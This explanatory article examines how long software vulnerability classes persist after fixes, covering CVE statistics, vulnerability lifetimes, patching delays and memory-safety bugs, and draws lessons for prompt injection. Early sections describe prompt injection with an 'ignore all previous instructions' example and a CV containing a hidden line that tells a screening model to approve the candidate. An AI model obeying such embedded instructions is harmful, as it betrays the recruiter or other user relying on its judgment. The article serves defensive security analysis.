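# How long vulnerability classes persist after fixes are known, and what this suggests for prompt injection

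## What does it mean for a class of vulnerability to persist?

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a particular system that an attacker can use. Programmers tend to repeat the same mistakes, and some of the resulting flaws have stayed common for decades after the way to prevent them became public knowledge. In *A Historical and Statistical Study of the Software Vulnerability Landscape*, Gueye and Mell (2021) analyzed the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of publicly disclosed flaws. They concluded that a few types of vulnerability dominated it from 2005 to 2019, with very little change.

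Gueye and Mell studied 118,173 database entries, each rated under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Analysts use this standard form to record how an attacker reaches a flaw, how hard the attack is, whether the attacker must log in first, and what damage follows. Gueye and Mell calculated how often each rating occurred each year and found that the order of the ten most frequent ratings barely changed. In both 2005 and 2019, most flaws were open to attack over a network, fairly easy to exploit and required no login. The pattern was the same in 55,441 ratings from 2015 to 2019 under a newer version of the scoring system. One of the few deviations, in 2014, occurred because a single organisation announced more than 800 flaws in phone apps at the same time.

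Gueye and Mell use "type" to mean a profile, though, such as "reachable over a network and easy to exploit", and very different mistakes can share a profile. They write that the underlying flaws "change dramatically from year to year". Their numbers therefore show that software stayed open to the same style of attack, but not necessarily that programmers kept making the same mistake.

Seeing that requires sorting the flaws by the kind of mistake that caused them. *A Decade of Reoccurring Software Weaknesses* (Gueye, Galhardo and colleagues, 2021) did this for 2011 to 2020. According to the summary in *CVE Breadcrumbs* (Garcia, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the yearly top tens for the whole decade drew on only 19 of 88 specific kinds of mistake, and injection and memory errors were the main ones. This is in slight tension with "change dramatically", since Gueye and Mell worked on both papers.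 Both statements can be true if the counts vary a lot from year to year while the leading group stays much the same.

### Vulnerabilities, classes and fixes

Suppose the code behind a web shop's search box inserts whatever a visitor types into a command in SQL, a language for querying databases. A visitor who types SQL instead of a product name may be able to read the shop's customer list. This flaw is a vulnerability. A vulnerability class consists of all the vulnerabilities that share one underlying mistake, and this one belongs to the class called SQL injection.

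Two public catalogues follow the same distinction. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public identifier for one known vulnerability. The CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a catalogue of types of weakness, which analysts use to sort CVEs into classes. MITRE (2025), the American non-profit behind the CWE, defines a weakness as a condition that could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), the catalogue held 956 weaknesses by October 2026. *Measurements of the Most Significant Software Security Weaknesses* (Galhardo, Mell and colleagues, 2020) found that the 17,308 CVEs of 2019 mapped to only 124 types.

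The shop's programmer can repair this search box but leave the same mistake on the next page. A root fix is a change that makes the class impossible wherever programmers apply it. For SQL injection, the root fix is the parameterised query, in which the program gives the database the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never reads the text as part of the command. A mitigation, such as a filter that rejects search terms containing suspicious SQL words, makes attacks rarer, harder or less damaging but leaves the mistake in place. The filter stops clumsy attacks, but an attacker can get through by finding a spelling it doesn't recognise.

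A class of vulnerability persists because of its inflow, the rate at which new vulnerabilities of that kind enter code or deployed systems. Fixing individual vulnerabilities quickly does not end the class. In the Apache Software Foundation's libraries, Garcia and colleagues found a median of 117 days between the disclosure of a flaw and the first release without it, but the same kinds of mistake kept recurring across the collection.

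Prompt injection, which at first looks similar to SQL injection, is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the system. MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the catalogue entry for the class since November 2024, gives a harmless example. A chatbot explains the difference between two catalogue numbers, and a user enters the second number followed by an order to ignore all previous instructions and write a pirate's poem about parrots.

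In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that the model reads, and needs no direct access to the system. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a line of text in a CV, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter doesn't see the line, but the model receives it and the recruiter's request as one run of text.

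David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks it is dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection. A database handles commands and data differently, so developers can fix the root cause of SQL injection by enforcing the boundary between them. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and has no such boundary to enforce. He therefore thinks prompt injection may never have a fix as complete as parameterised queries are for SQL injection.

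### When the clock starts

How long a class has persisted depends on the starting date, and there are at least four candidates. The SQL injection dates below follow David C's rough history, in which people first described the attack in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and a decade of breaches led to better defaults.

| The clock starts when | SQL injection | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
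| someone first describes the class in public | 1990s: nearly 30 years | 2022: about 4 years |
| a root fix first exists | probably also the 1990s: nearly 30 years | not started, if David C is right |
| the fix becomes the default | around 2010 or later: 16 years at most | not started |
| the fix reaches most deployed systems | later still, with no agreed date | not started |

The second date for SQL injection is partly a guess, because database libraries offered the root fix, parameterised queries, as a programming convenience before most web developers had heard of the attack. The last date is even less certain. If we assume it is 2020 and count from there, SQL injection has persisted for six years rather than nearly thirty.

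All of these starting points are valid, but they measure different things. Measuring from the first description shows how long people have been exposed to a known danger, which is useful when deciding whether to deploy a system. Measuring from the root fix captures only the time during which people could have used a remedy but didn't. Measuring from the new default mostly shows how long old code stays in use. If a class is still common long after its fix has reached most systems, either the fix was only a mitigation or the measurements are picking up something else.

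The choice of starting point matters even more for prompt injection, because it isn't clear that a fix is known. Anyone who expects prompt injection to outlast its fix by decades, as SQL injection did, is assuming that a fix exists. To cover classes with and without a known fix, a persistence curve therefore has to track how common or how exploited a class is in each year after its fix or mitigation became known.

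### Four yardsticks

The vertical axis of such a curve is also a choice. The simplest measure is the CVE count, the number of catalogue entries in a class. It rises when people find and register flaws, and may have little to do with how many flaws programmers write.

The number of new CVEs can rise because more vulnerabilities are being catalogued, even if software is no less secure. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) lists 3,009 new CVEs for November 2025 and 17,223 for November 2026. Software is very unlikely to have become almost six times worse in a year. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) traces most of the unexpected growth in the first months of 2026 to two organisations that had expanded their cataloguing. One of them, GitHub, went from 785 entries in January to April 2025 to 4,313 in the same months of 2026, largely by giving CVE numbers to old advisories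 that had none.

That explanation does not account for the rest of the year. Gamblin's revised forecast for November was 5,593, about a third of the actual number. Epoch AI notes that a large jump coincided with the April announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find vulnerabilities by itself. Many of the flaws AI finds are old. Gamblin mentions 271 legacy bugs that an Anthropic model found and Mozilla then fixed in a single version of Firefox. The catalogue dates each flaw by when it was published, so a mistake made years ago can appear in the curve as a 2026 flaw.

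People who run these databases have complained about such statistics for a long time. Christey and Martin (2013), in *Buying Into the Bias*, described four sources of distortion:

- selection, meaning which software and which kinds of flaw researchers choose to look at;
- publication, meaning what they and the databases then make public;
- abstraction, meaning whether a database gives ten similar flaws one identifier or ten;
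- measurement, meaning errors in analysing or rating a flaw.

In their best example, one researcher with simple methods went looking for symlink flaws in August 2008. These flaws let an attacker misuse a file that points to another file. The search caused a visible spike for the whole class in a ten-year record.

Sorting vulnerabilities by class has also become harder. In April 2026, NIST, the US standards agency that maintains the National Vulnerability Database, stopped trying to analyse every CVE, after submissions had risen by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). Trends by class drawn from that database may be based on less complete classification after that date.

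Lists of "most dangerous" weaknesses have the same problems. MITRE's *Stubborn Weaknesses in the CWE Top 25* (2023) names 15 weaknesses, including SQL injection, that appeared in every edition of its annual list from 2019 to 2023. The ranking formula is supposed to weigh frequency against severity. But when Galhardo and colleagues tested it on the 2019 data, lists of any length differed by at most three entries from a ranking by number of CVEs alone, so staying on the list for five years more or less means having many CVEs in each of those years.

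Share is the percentage of all vulnerabilities that one class accounts for. It helps against a general surge in reporting, since a surge that lifts every class equally leaves the shares alone. But it can mislead in a way that a raw count cannot. Take 100 vulnerabilities, of which 70 are memory bugs (mistakes in how a program uses its working memory) and 30 are of other kinds:

70 / (70 + 30) = 70 percent

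Next year there are again 70 memory bugs, while the others rise from 30 to 70:

70 / (70 + 70) = 50 percent

A vulnerability class's share of all bugs depends only on the ratio between that class and everything else, so it needs at least one absolute number beside it. If a product has 70 memory bugs and 30 others, and the others rise to 70, the memory-bug share falls from 70 to 50 percent even though no memory bug has gone. The share would also fall to 50 percent if memory bugs dropped to 30 and the others stayed at 30, which would be a real improvement. If better testing instead halved both original counts, to 35 and 15, the share would stay at 70 percent even though half the memory bugs had disappeared. The best-known figure in the field, the roughly 70 percent for memory bugs at Microsoft and in Chrome, has the same limitation.

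The incidence rate avoids the problem by counting applications instead of flaws. It is the percentage of tested applications that contain at least one vulnerability of a given class, so other classes do not affect it. It is the main measure used for the OWASP Top 10, a list of the most critical risks to web applications that the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project updates every few years. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) draws on contributed results from more than 2.8 million applications.

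OWASP's incidence rate counts an application with four instances of a flaw the same as one with 4,000. OWASP chose this measure because automated tools report every instance, while human testers tend to report a repeated flaw once. As a result, a firm can remove 3,996 of the 4,000 flaws in an application without changing the rate. The rate also omits flaws that testers cannot yet look for at scale, and OWASP says that building a reliable test can take years. OWASP therefore fills only eight of the places in its Top 10 from data and the other two from a survey of practitioners. The tested applications are also not a random sample of the world's software, since they come from companies that chose to contribute.

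The first three yardsticks concern flaws whether or not anyone attacks them, while the fourth, share of breaches, concerns harm that has already happened. Its standard source is the Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report, an annual analysis of security incidents and breaches by the American telecommunications company. Verizon counts an incident as a breach once someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. Where the evidence allows, the analysts record the initial access vector, which is how the attacker first got in.

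This measure comes closest to what most people care about, but it leaves out every attack that nobody noticed or reported, and Verizon concedes that secrecy often hides details even of the cases it has. It also depends on which methods attackers choose, so a class can fall in the breach figures because attackers have found something easier, even though the flaws remain. And because it is a share, it can rise or fall when only the number of other breaches changes, as the share for memory bugs can.

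These measures can give conflicting results for the same class. David C wrote in December 2025 that SQL injection is now rare in websites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025) reported that it had risen from third to second on MITRE's list for that year. Both may be right, because CVEs cover disclosed flaws in software that many people use. A flaw in a shop's home-made search box would normally not get one, while new, badly written plug-ins could keep the count high even if the typical website is safe.

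The catalogue is close to useless for prompt injection so far. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, an index from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists 29 vulnerabilities under the prompt injection label, the newest from November 2026, a month with more than 17,000 new CVEs. Part of the reason is the label, since MITRE advises analysts that an indirect case, such as the hidden line in the CV, might have a different root cause and belong under another number. Researchers mostly rely on the attack success rate, which is the percentage of attempted prompt injections that achieve the attacker's goal in a given test. It measures how well a system resists a chosen set of attacks, but doesn't count how many deployed systems are vulnerable to them.

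## How fast do individual vulnerabilities disappear, and why can their class outlive them?

A year's CVE count includes both new and old flaws, so interpreting it requires some idea of how long a vulnerability lasts. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) measured this for 11 open-source projects written mainly in C or C++, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Chromium.

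### From the mistake to the fix

Alexopoulos and colleagues define a vulnerability's lifetime as the time between the change that introduced it into a project's code and the change that fixed it. Open-source projects keep a dated record of every change, so the fix is fairly easy to date. The researchers matched 5,914 of the 11,959 CVEs in the projects they studied to at least one fix. The change that introduced the vulnerability is much harder to date, because programmers rarely know that they are adding one.

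Their method estimates when a flaw was introduced by using the project's history to find when someone last changed each line the fix removed and the lines next to those it added. This usually gives several dates, so the researchers averaged them, giving more weight to dates that came up for more lines. They tested the method on 1,171 CVEs whose origin others had already traced. The lifetime estimates were 117 days too long on average, and the individual errors had a standard deviation of 932 days. The method is therefore too imprecise to date a single flaw, but in a large group the errors mostly cancel. For a group of 100 flaws, the margin of error on the mean is about 176 days either way. The method works only on C and C++ files, which left 5,436 CVEs with an estimated lifetime.

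The mean was 1,501 days, a little over four years. Projects differed a lot:

| Project | Mean lifetime (days) | Median lifetime (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 758 | 585 |
| Firefox | 1,339 | 1,082 |
| Linux kernel | 1,733 | 1,364 |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 2,602 | 2,509 |
| Tcpdump (network analysis tool) | 3,169 | 3,236 |
| All CVEs | 1,501 | 1,078 |

The lifetimes closely follow an exponential distribution, which means that a flaw's chance of disappearing tomorrow doesn't depend on how long it has already been there. The chance is about 1 in 1,500 per day, or roughly one in five per year, for a flaw from last week and a flaw from 2005 alike. The fraction still in the code after t days is

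e^(−t / 1501)

Setting this to one half gives a half-life of 1,501 × ln 2 ≈ 1,041 days, close to the measured median. The curve fits well up to about 5,000 days, a range that includes 98 percent of the flaws. Beyond that, there are fewer flaws than the curve predicts, as expected, since a flaw can't be older than the code.

Alexopoulos and colleagues did not find clear evidence that some classes last because their members are harder to find. They sorted flaws into six broad groups, and within each of Linux, Firefox and Chromium, the differences in lifetime between groups were not statistically significant. With all projects combined, input-checking flaws had lasted 1,354 days on average and memory errors 1,634, but this gap came from the mix of projects, since some are slow to find flaws of every type and also have more of a particular type.

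A larger dataset suggests that a bug's type somewhat affects how long it lasts. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, traced 125,183 Linux bugs, including those that didn't affect security. The bugs lasted 2.1 years on average, but buffer overflows (a common memory error) averaged 3.1 years, and race conditions (which cause trouble only when two operations happen in an unlucky order) averaged 5.1. Qu assigned the types by searching developers' notes for keywords, so the categories are rough. Even if the figures are accurate, a difference of this size can't explain why a class stays common for thirty years.

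### Do better search tools shorten lifetimes?

Fuzzing tools look for bugs automatically by feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs and watching for crashes. Open-source projects widely adopted fuzzing around 2016, and it is well suited to finding memory errors. Alexopoulos and colleagues therefore expected the lifetimes of Linux memory flaws to rise for a while, as fuzzing uncovered very old ones, and then to fall considerably. They saw neither change in the data up to 2020, where the lifetimes of memory flaws followed the same trend as those of all other flaws.

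One reason may be that fuzzing a large program can keep turning up old flaws for years. Two of the five longest-lived flaws with a known origin were in Linux's USB drivers for more than 13 years. A fuzzer found them in 2019, although researchers had already reported a batch of USB flaws in 2017. Another reason is that the data contain only CVEs. One fuzzer alone had led to more than 3,000 fixes in Linux, and most of those bugs never got a CVE number. The result is therefore only weak evidence against fuzzing, and Alexopoulos and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

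Qu found signs of faster bug discovery. Of the known bugs that entered Linux in 2014, developers fixed 31 percent within a year, while for 2022 the figure was 69 percent. However, these percentages cover only bugs found by January 2026, and the 69 percent will fall as people find more bugs from 2022.

The mean lifetime of 1,501 days includes only vulnerabilities that someone has found and fixed. If some of the others are close to impossible to find, the true mean is longer.

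### What newer studies add

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly give longer lifetimes. In *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026) looked at 6,464 CVEs since February 2024, when the kernel's developers began to issue their own CVE numbers. The median time from a flaw's introduction to its fix was 1,976 days, or 5.4 years. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier Linux median of 1,364 days, because the kernel team now gives a number to almost any fix for a weakness, and the study counted a flaw once for each kernel version in which it appeared. Of the six long-term versions it followed, which the developers keep repairing for years, the newest had a median of 1,112 days and the oldest had a median of 2,677.

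Severity made practically no difference to how long flaws lasted. The median lifetime was 2,115 days for flaws rated critical and 1,562 for those rated low. These lifetimes start when the mistake enters the code, so a long one need not mean negligence, because nobody can hurry to fix a flaw they don't know about. Fixes come faster once a flaw is public. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2023) followed about 9,800 projects and found a median of 34 days from the first public sign of a flaw to the last change dealing with it, with a 20 percent chance that the flaw was still unfixed after 150 days. The study left out fixes that took more than a year, so the real figures must be somewhat worse. Even so, most of a vulnerability's lifetime evidently passes before it becomes public.

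Vulnerabilities also last for years on average outside C and C++. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (Akhavani, Ousat and Kharraz, 2025) covers 31,267 vulnerability reports for open-source packages, which are pieces of code that programmers build into their own software. It measures the time from the first release with a flaw to the first release that fixed it. The average ranged from 847 days for Rust packages to 1,473 days for Ruby packages. Across all the package collections, it rose from 1,056 to 1,956 days over the study period, which began in 2017.

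Alexopoulos and colleagues had also seen an increase, of about 43 days per year. They thought the most likely explanation was that new vulnerabilities were arriving at least as fast as people were fixing old ones, while the code as a whole got older. A more hopeful explanation is that programmers now make fewer new mistakes, so the flaws that remain to be found are mostly old. But then young flaws should become rare among the fixes and the distribution should change shape, whereas it stayed exponential while its mean grew. Code age probably explains part of the rise in packages too, since a five-year-old collection can't contain a ten-year-old flaw.

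### Stock and inflow

A class consists of a stock of vulnerabilities, most of them undiscovered. Programmers add to the stock, and people who find and fix flaws take away from it. If each flaw has the same chance of disappearing on any given day, as the exponential distribution implies, then

change in stock per year = inflow − stock / mean lifetime

Suppose that programmers add 100 vulnerabilities of some class every year and that the mean lifetime is 1,501 days, or 4.11 years. The stock grows until as many flaws leave as enter, which happens at

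100 × 4.11 = 411 vulnerabilities

and it stays there for as long as the inflow does. After ten years, 91 percent of the flaws from the starting year have gone, but there are still 411. This is how a class can outlive its members by decades even though people keep fixing them. Nothing in the arithmetic is specific to one class, although whether prompt injection has a comparable rate of removal is another matter.

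The model also helps with interpreting CVE counts. When the stock is steady, people find as many flaws each year as programmers add, which is 100 here, however good the search tools are. If better tools suddenly halve the mean lifetime, people at first find 200 a year, so the CVE count doubles even though the software is getting safer. This one-time improvement shrinks the stock to about 206, where it levels off, and the yearly count drifts back to 100. Halving the number of flaws added each year would also bring the stock to about 206, but people would then find only 50 a year.

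AI tools for finding vulnerabilities may now be doing something like this on a large scale, which would fit the surge of CVEs in 2026. In *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, proposed checking how thorough the tools are by looking at the age of newly reported vulnerabilities. If the tools can find nearly everything, they will soon run out of old flaws, and that age should fall towards zero.

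Curl showed little sign of that in the spring. *more views on curl vulnerabilities* (2025) had put the average age at about eight years and the median at six to seven. In March 2026 Stenberg, posting as bagder, reported that the average was still eight years and that one newly discovered flaw had set a record of 24.97 years. But an average over all of curl's past vulnerabilities moves slowly, and a good tool should turn up old flaws first. The number of finds has jumped. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg announced 22 fixes for a single release in October 2026. As of mid-2025, the record for an entire year was 24.

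Fixing vulnerabilities may now be slower than finding them. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Anthropic ran its model Claude Mythos Preview on 281 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. Outside security firms checked 1,900 of them and confirmed about 91 percent. Project maintainers received 1,596 reports, but only 97 fixes had gone into the code by 22 May 2026.

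### What happens when the inflow stops

If nobody adds new flaws of a class, the number that remain decays exponentially, at the same rate as any group of individual vulnerabilities. With the mean lifetime of 4.11 years, that number falls by a factor of e^(5 / 4.11), or 3.4, in five years. It takes 4.11 × ln 100, or about 19 years, to fall to 1 percent of the original number.

In practice programmers don't all change their habits on the same day. In 2024 Google published a simulation of a gradual change for memory bugs. In the simulation, programmers leave old code mostly alone, apart from fixing bugs, and write more and more of their new code in memory-safe languages such as Rust, which rule out most memory bugs by design. Google based its assumptions on Android and other projects of its own:

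- the total amount of code doubles every six years;
- vulnerabilities last 2.5 years on average;
- new code takes ten years to move to memory-safe languages, following an S-shaped curve that is slow at the start and at the end.

By the final year, the simulated project contains more unsafe code than at the start but far fewer memory vulnerabilities. Most of the unsafe code is old by then, and people have had years to find its flaws.

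The assumed lifetime makes a large difference. The table compares Google's figure with the one from Alexopoulos and colleagues. Its last row replaces the S-curve with a simpler case where the inflow falls linearly to zero over ten years and the project doesn't grow.

| | Mean lifetime 4.11 years | Mean lifetime 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stock with 100 new flaws a year | 411 | 250 |
| Reduction 5 years after inflow stops | 3.4-fold | 7.4-fold |
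| Time to 1 percent if inflow stops at once | about 19 years | about 11.5 years |
| Time to 1 percent if inflow falls to zero over 10 years | about 25 years | about 18 years |

Even with a root fix that everyone eventually uses in new code, a class may therefore take about two decades to disappear almost completely, though most of the benefit comes earlier. In the gradual case with the shorter lifetime, about three quarters of the stock of vulnerabilities is gone after ten years.

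The simulation's results depend on assumptions, some of which are open to doubt. Google cites Alexopoulos and colleagues for the claim that the vast majority of vulnerabilities are in new or recently modified code. But in the data Alexopoulos and colleagues collected, half of the flaws were almost three years old or older when they were fixed. Their paper also cites earlier research in which the rate of new discoveries did not clearly fall as software aged. Where it did fall, people may have been looking less hard. If fixing flaws doesn't noticeably reduce the number that remain, old code is less safe than the model implies. Android's actual record, in which memory bugs fell sharply after 2019, is better evidence than the simulation.

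Growth causes a further problem, because it makes lifetimes look shorter than they are. In a growing project, programmers added more flaws last year than ten years ago, so young flaws are overrepresented among those that people find. If the inflow grows at a steady rate, the correction is

1 / true mean lifetime = 1 / measured mean lifetime − growth rate

A doubling every six years is a growth rate of about 0.116 per year. At that rate, a measured mean of 4.11 years would correspond to a true mean of about 7.8, and the stock would take 36 years instead of 19 to fall to 1 percent. The 11 projects may have grown more slowly, which would make the correction smaller, but the correction always lengthens the estimated lifetime.

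### After the patch

All these lifetimes end when a fix enters the project's own code. People who run the software still have to install the fix, and attackers can keep exploiting the flaw until they do.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers are already using. Verizon reports that organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of these in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before, and that the median time to a complete fix rose from 32 to 43 days. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*, the figures cover 13,000 organisations, and Verizon blames the decline on the growing number of flaws. The typical organisation had 50 percent more of them to patch than a year earlier.

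Some of the data came from Qualys, which sells vulnerability management tools. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives Qualys's figures in more detail, counting instances, each roughly one flaw on one machine. Four weeks after a flaw joined CISA's list, 35 percent of its instances were still open, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. Qualys puts the median time from detecting an instance to closing it at nine days, unchanged from before. This is much shorter than Verizon's 43 days, probably because an organisation has to patch every affected machine before the flaw counts as fully fixed.

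Abbasi argues that defenders are working as fast as ever but can't keep up with the load, which grew from 68.7 million vulnerability instances to 527.3 million in four years. Qualys has an interest in that conclusion because it sells automation as the remedy, and part of the growth may come from scanning more machines. But organisations did close a record number of instances in 2025, which supports the argument.

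Patching slows over time, and the share of instances still open levels off at 9 percent, or about 47 million, which Abbasi expects to stay open under current practices. An exponential decline that left 35 percent open after four weeks would leave only about 0.1 percent after six months. Some machines are patched within days and others apparently never are, so a half-life estimated from the first few weeks would badly underestimate how long attackers can find a target.

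The tail of long-lived vulnerabilities is much larger where software depends on other software. *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* (2023) examines the main public collection of Java libraries, which held 541,753 libraries in April 2023. A library is a package of reusable code, and many libraries depend on others, which depend on others in turn. The paper traces these chains of dependencies for more than 1,800 vulnerabilities and counts a library as affected if its latest version still relied on a vulnerable version of another library.

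Their main example is Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in log4j-core, a library that programs use to keep logs. The maintainers patched it quickly. The share of dependent libraries that were affected fell to 65 percent within three months, but then it fell more slowly and took 308 days to reach half. Fifteen months after disclosure, the researchers checked 9,220 Java projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of the 973 that used log4j-core, 392 still had a vulnerable version.

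Log4Shell was one of the better cases. When the researchers collected their data, about 59 percent of the vulnerabilities still affected more than half of their downstream libraries. Only 196, or about 9 percent, had ever disappeared from every downstream library. These numbers somewhat overstate the danger. Some of the vulnerabilities were recent, an affected library may never run the faulty code, and an abandoned library counts as affected forever because its latest version never changes.

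The main cause is that Java programmers specify one exact version of a dependency in 99 percent of cases, because a newer one might break something. A patch then spreads only as fast as each maintainer along the chain adopts it, and one who doesn't can delay everyone whose software depends on theirs. Meanwhile, people keep releasing new software that contains the old flaw, even after a patch is published. For 39 percent of the vulnerabilities, at least one new affected version came out in the month of the data collection.

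## Why did memory safety bugs stay near seventy percent, and what reduced them?

For more than a decade, memory safety bugs, which let a program read or write memory it shouldn't, made up about 70 percent of the CVEs that Microsoft fixed each year. The share stayed high because programmers kept adding new bugs as the company patched old ones. Android is the best-documented case of a large project that reduced the number of new memory safety bugs, mainly by changing the languages its programmers use for new code.

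### Two ways to misuse memory

A buffer overflow happens when a program writes past the end of a buffer, a block of memory set aside to hold data. Suppose a program reserves 16 memory cells for a user's name, and the cells just after them hold the address of the instruction to run next. If an attacker sends a 40-character name and the program copies all of it, the last 24 characters overwrite whatever lies beyond the buffer, including that address. By choosing those characters carefully, the attacker can make the program jump to code of their choice.

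A use-after-free bug occurs when a program uses memory it has already released. Suppose a browser sets aside memory for an image, and two parts of the browser each store the memory's location in a pointer. A script on the web page deletes the image, so the first part releases the memory for reuse, but the second part keeps its pointer. The script then fills the same memory with the attacker's data. When the second part next uses its pointer, it treats this data as the image, which may let the attacker choose what code runs.

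C and C++ allow both mistakes because, by default, they leave the programmer to ensure that each write stays inside its buffer and each pointer still leads to live data. Most other languages check buffer limits automatically, and many use a garbage collector, which runs alongside the program and frees memory only when nothing refers to it any more. Microsoft (2019) explained that operating system kernels and networking code can't tolerate that much overhead, so the languages used for them are usually not memory-safe.

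The danger is about as old as C. In 1972 James Anderson described, in a planning study for the US Air Force, how a user could overwrite parts of an operating system that failed to check addresses. The Morris worm of 1988, one of the first programs to spread by itself across the internet, got into some machines through a buffer overflow. In 1996 an article in the hacker magazine *Phrack* taught a wide audience how to write buffer overflow attacks. Use-after-free bugs got less attention until about 2007, when researchers demonstrated a general way to exploit them.

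A practical alternative for systems code took much longer. Ada dates from the early 1980s, and the US Defense Department required it for a time. It checks buffer limits, but its programmers could still free memory too early, and it never displaced C in commercial software. Java (1995) and C# (2000) prevented both mistakes by using a garbage collector, which was acceptable for applications but not for most kernels. Rust, which began at Mozilla and reached its first stable version in 2015, was the first widely adopted language to prevent both mistakes without a garbage collector. Its compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that could use the memory after its owner has released it. Programmers can lift some of these restrictions, but only in blocks of code marked unsafe.

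By 2026, people had known about buffer overflows for 54 years, but a root fix suitable for kernels and browsers had been stable for only 11. Most of the period covered by the 70 percent figure came before that fix. It is therefore a little unfair to say that systems programmers spent half a century refusing to stop making memory errors. The criticism is fairer for software that could have run with a garbage collector.

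### What the seventy percent counts

Microsoft's figure comes from a 2019 talk by its engineer Matt Miller at the BlueHat IL security conference. Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) repeated it. The figure covers vulnerabilities of every severity that Microsoft fixed in its products and gave a CVE, grouped by the year of the patch. It excludes bugs fixed without a CVE, such as those fixed before a product went on sale. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Software Memory Safety* (2023), gives the period as 2006 to 2018.

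Chrome's figure comes from a narrower set of bugs. *Memory safety*, a page by Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is built, analyses 912 bugs found since 2015. All of them affected the Stable channel, the version ordinary users run, and Google had rated them high or critical. Around 70 percent (roughly 640) were memory safety problems, and half of those (roughly 320) were use-after-free bugs.

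The two figures match partly by coincidence. Microsoft counted every flaw, while Chrome counted only serious ones, and Google has found that memory bugs tend to be more severe than other vulnerabilities. Chrome's share would probably have been lower if it had counted every flaw too.

The number of memory safety bugs can also grow while their share stays steady. Microsoft wrote in 2019 that the problem was getting worse as it wrote more code and used more open-source software. Total vulnerabilities in Microsoft's products rose from 540 in a year about a decade ago to 1,360 in 2024, according to the *Microsoft Vulnerabilities Report 2026* (2026), an annual report by the security vendor BeyondTrust. BeyondTrust attributes most of the increase to Microsoft selling more products, and some of it to Microsoft looking harder for vulnerabilities.

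### Why patching, mitigations and fuzzing left it there

Google divides the industry's earlier efforts into three generations, beginning with patching, which removes single vulnerabilities but leaves the inflow as it was.

Exploit mitigations, which make a memory bug harder to use, came next. One of the oldest is the stack canary. The compiler places a secret random number between a buffer and the address that an overflow would target, and the program checks the number before it uses the address. An attacker who overwrites the address in a straight run from the buffer also overwrites the number, so the check fails and the program stops. A canary doesn't protect against a use-after-free, and it fails if the attacker can read the number first. Another mitigation, control-flow integrity, checks before certain jumps that the destination is one the program could legitimately reach. Attackers responded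 by building attacks out of permitted jumps. Both mitigations also slow the program somewhat every time it runs.

Even a perfect mitigation might not have lowered the 70 percent share. An overflow that a canary always catches is still a flaw in the code, and it may well still get a CVE. The steady share is therefore weak evidence that mitigations failed. Judging them requires knowing how many flaws attackers exploited and how hard that was, which CVE counts don't measure.

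The third generation was proactive searching, mainly by fuzzing. This removed bugs but needed constant effort. Google writes that much code went unfuzzed because it had to keep pressing teams to fuzz their code, sort through the results and fix what they found, and that vulnerabilities still turned up in heavily fuzzed code. Microsoft complained in 2019 that fuzzers left its developers with "haystacks of crashes" and that the better tools for analysing code took a month or two to learn. Since fuzzers are especially good at finding memory errors, they may even have helped to keep these errors' share of vulnerabilities high.

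Chrome's engineers also relied on sandboxing, which limits what an attacker can do with a memory bug. The browser handles web pages in separate processes with few privileges, so an attacker who takes over one of them can't easily reach the rest of the computer. The Chromium project wrote that this huge effort had only just kept it ahead of attackers and was reaching its limits. Each extra process uses memory, and on a phone the system makes room by closing other apps and tabs. Some components, such as the one for network traffic, handle data from many sites at once, so a break-in there exposes more than a single page.

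Under Chromium's "Rule of 2", code may have at most two of three properties: it handles untrustworthy data, it is written in an unsafe language, or it runs with high privileges. The rule sometimes stopped developers from shipping a feature because an additional sandboxed process would have used too many resources. The memory safety bugs were also spread evenly through the code, so there was no small, especially bad part to rewrite.

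### What Android did differently

Around 2019, the Android team began to move new development to memory-safe languages. It left most of the old C and C++ in place and concentrated on making Rust, C++ and Kotlin (a memory-safe language common in Android apps) work together easily. Google reported that memory bugs fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, put the share below 20 percent for 2025, with about two months of the year left. These figures cover changes to the Android platform that Google wrote or took from open-source projects.

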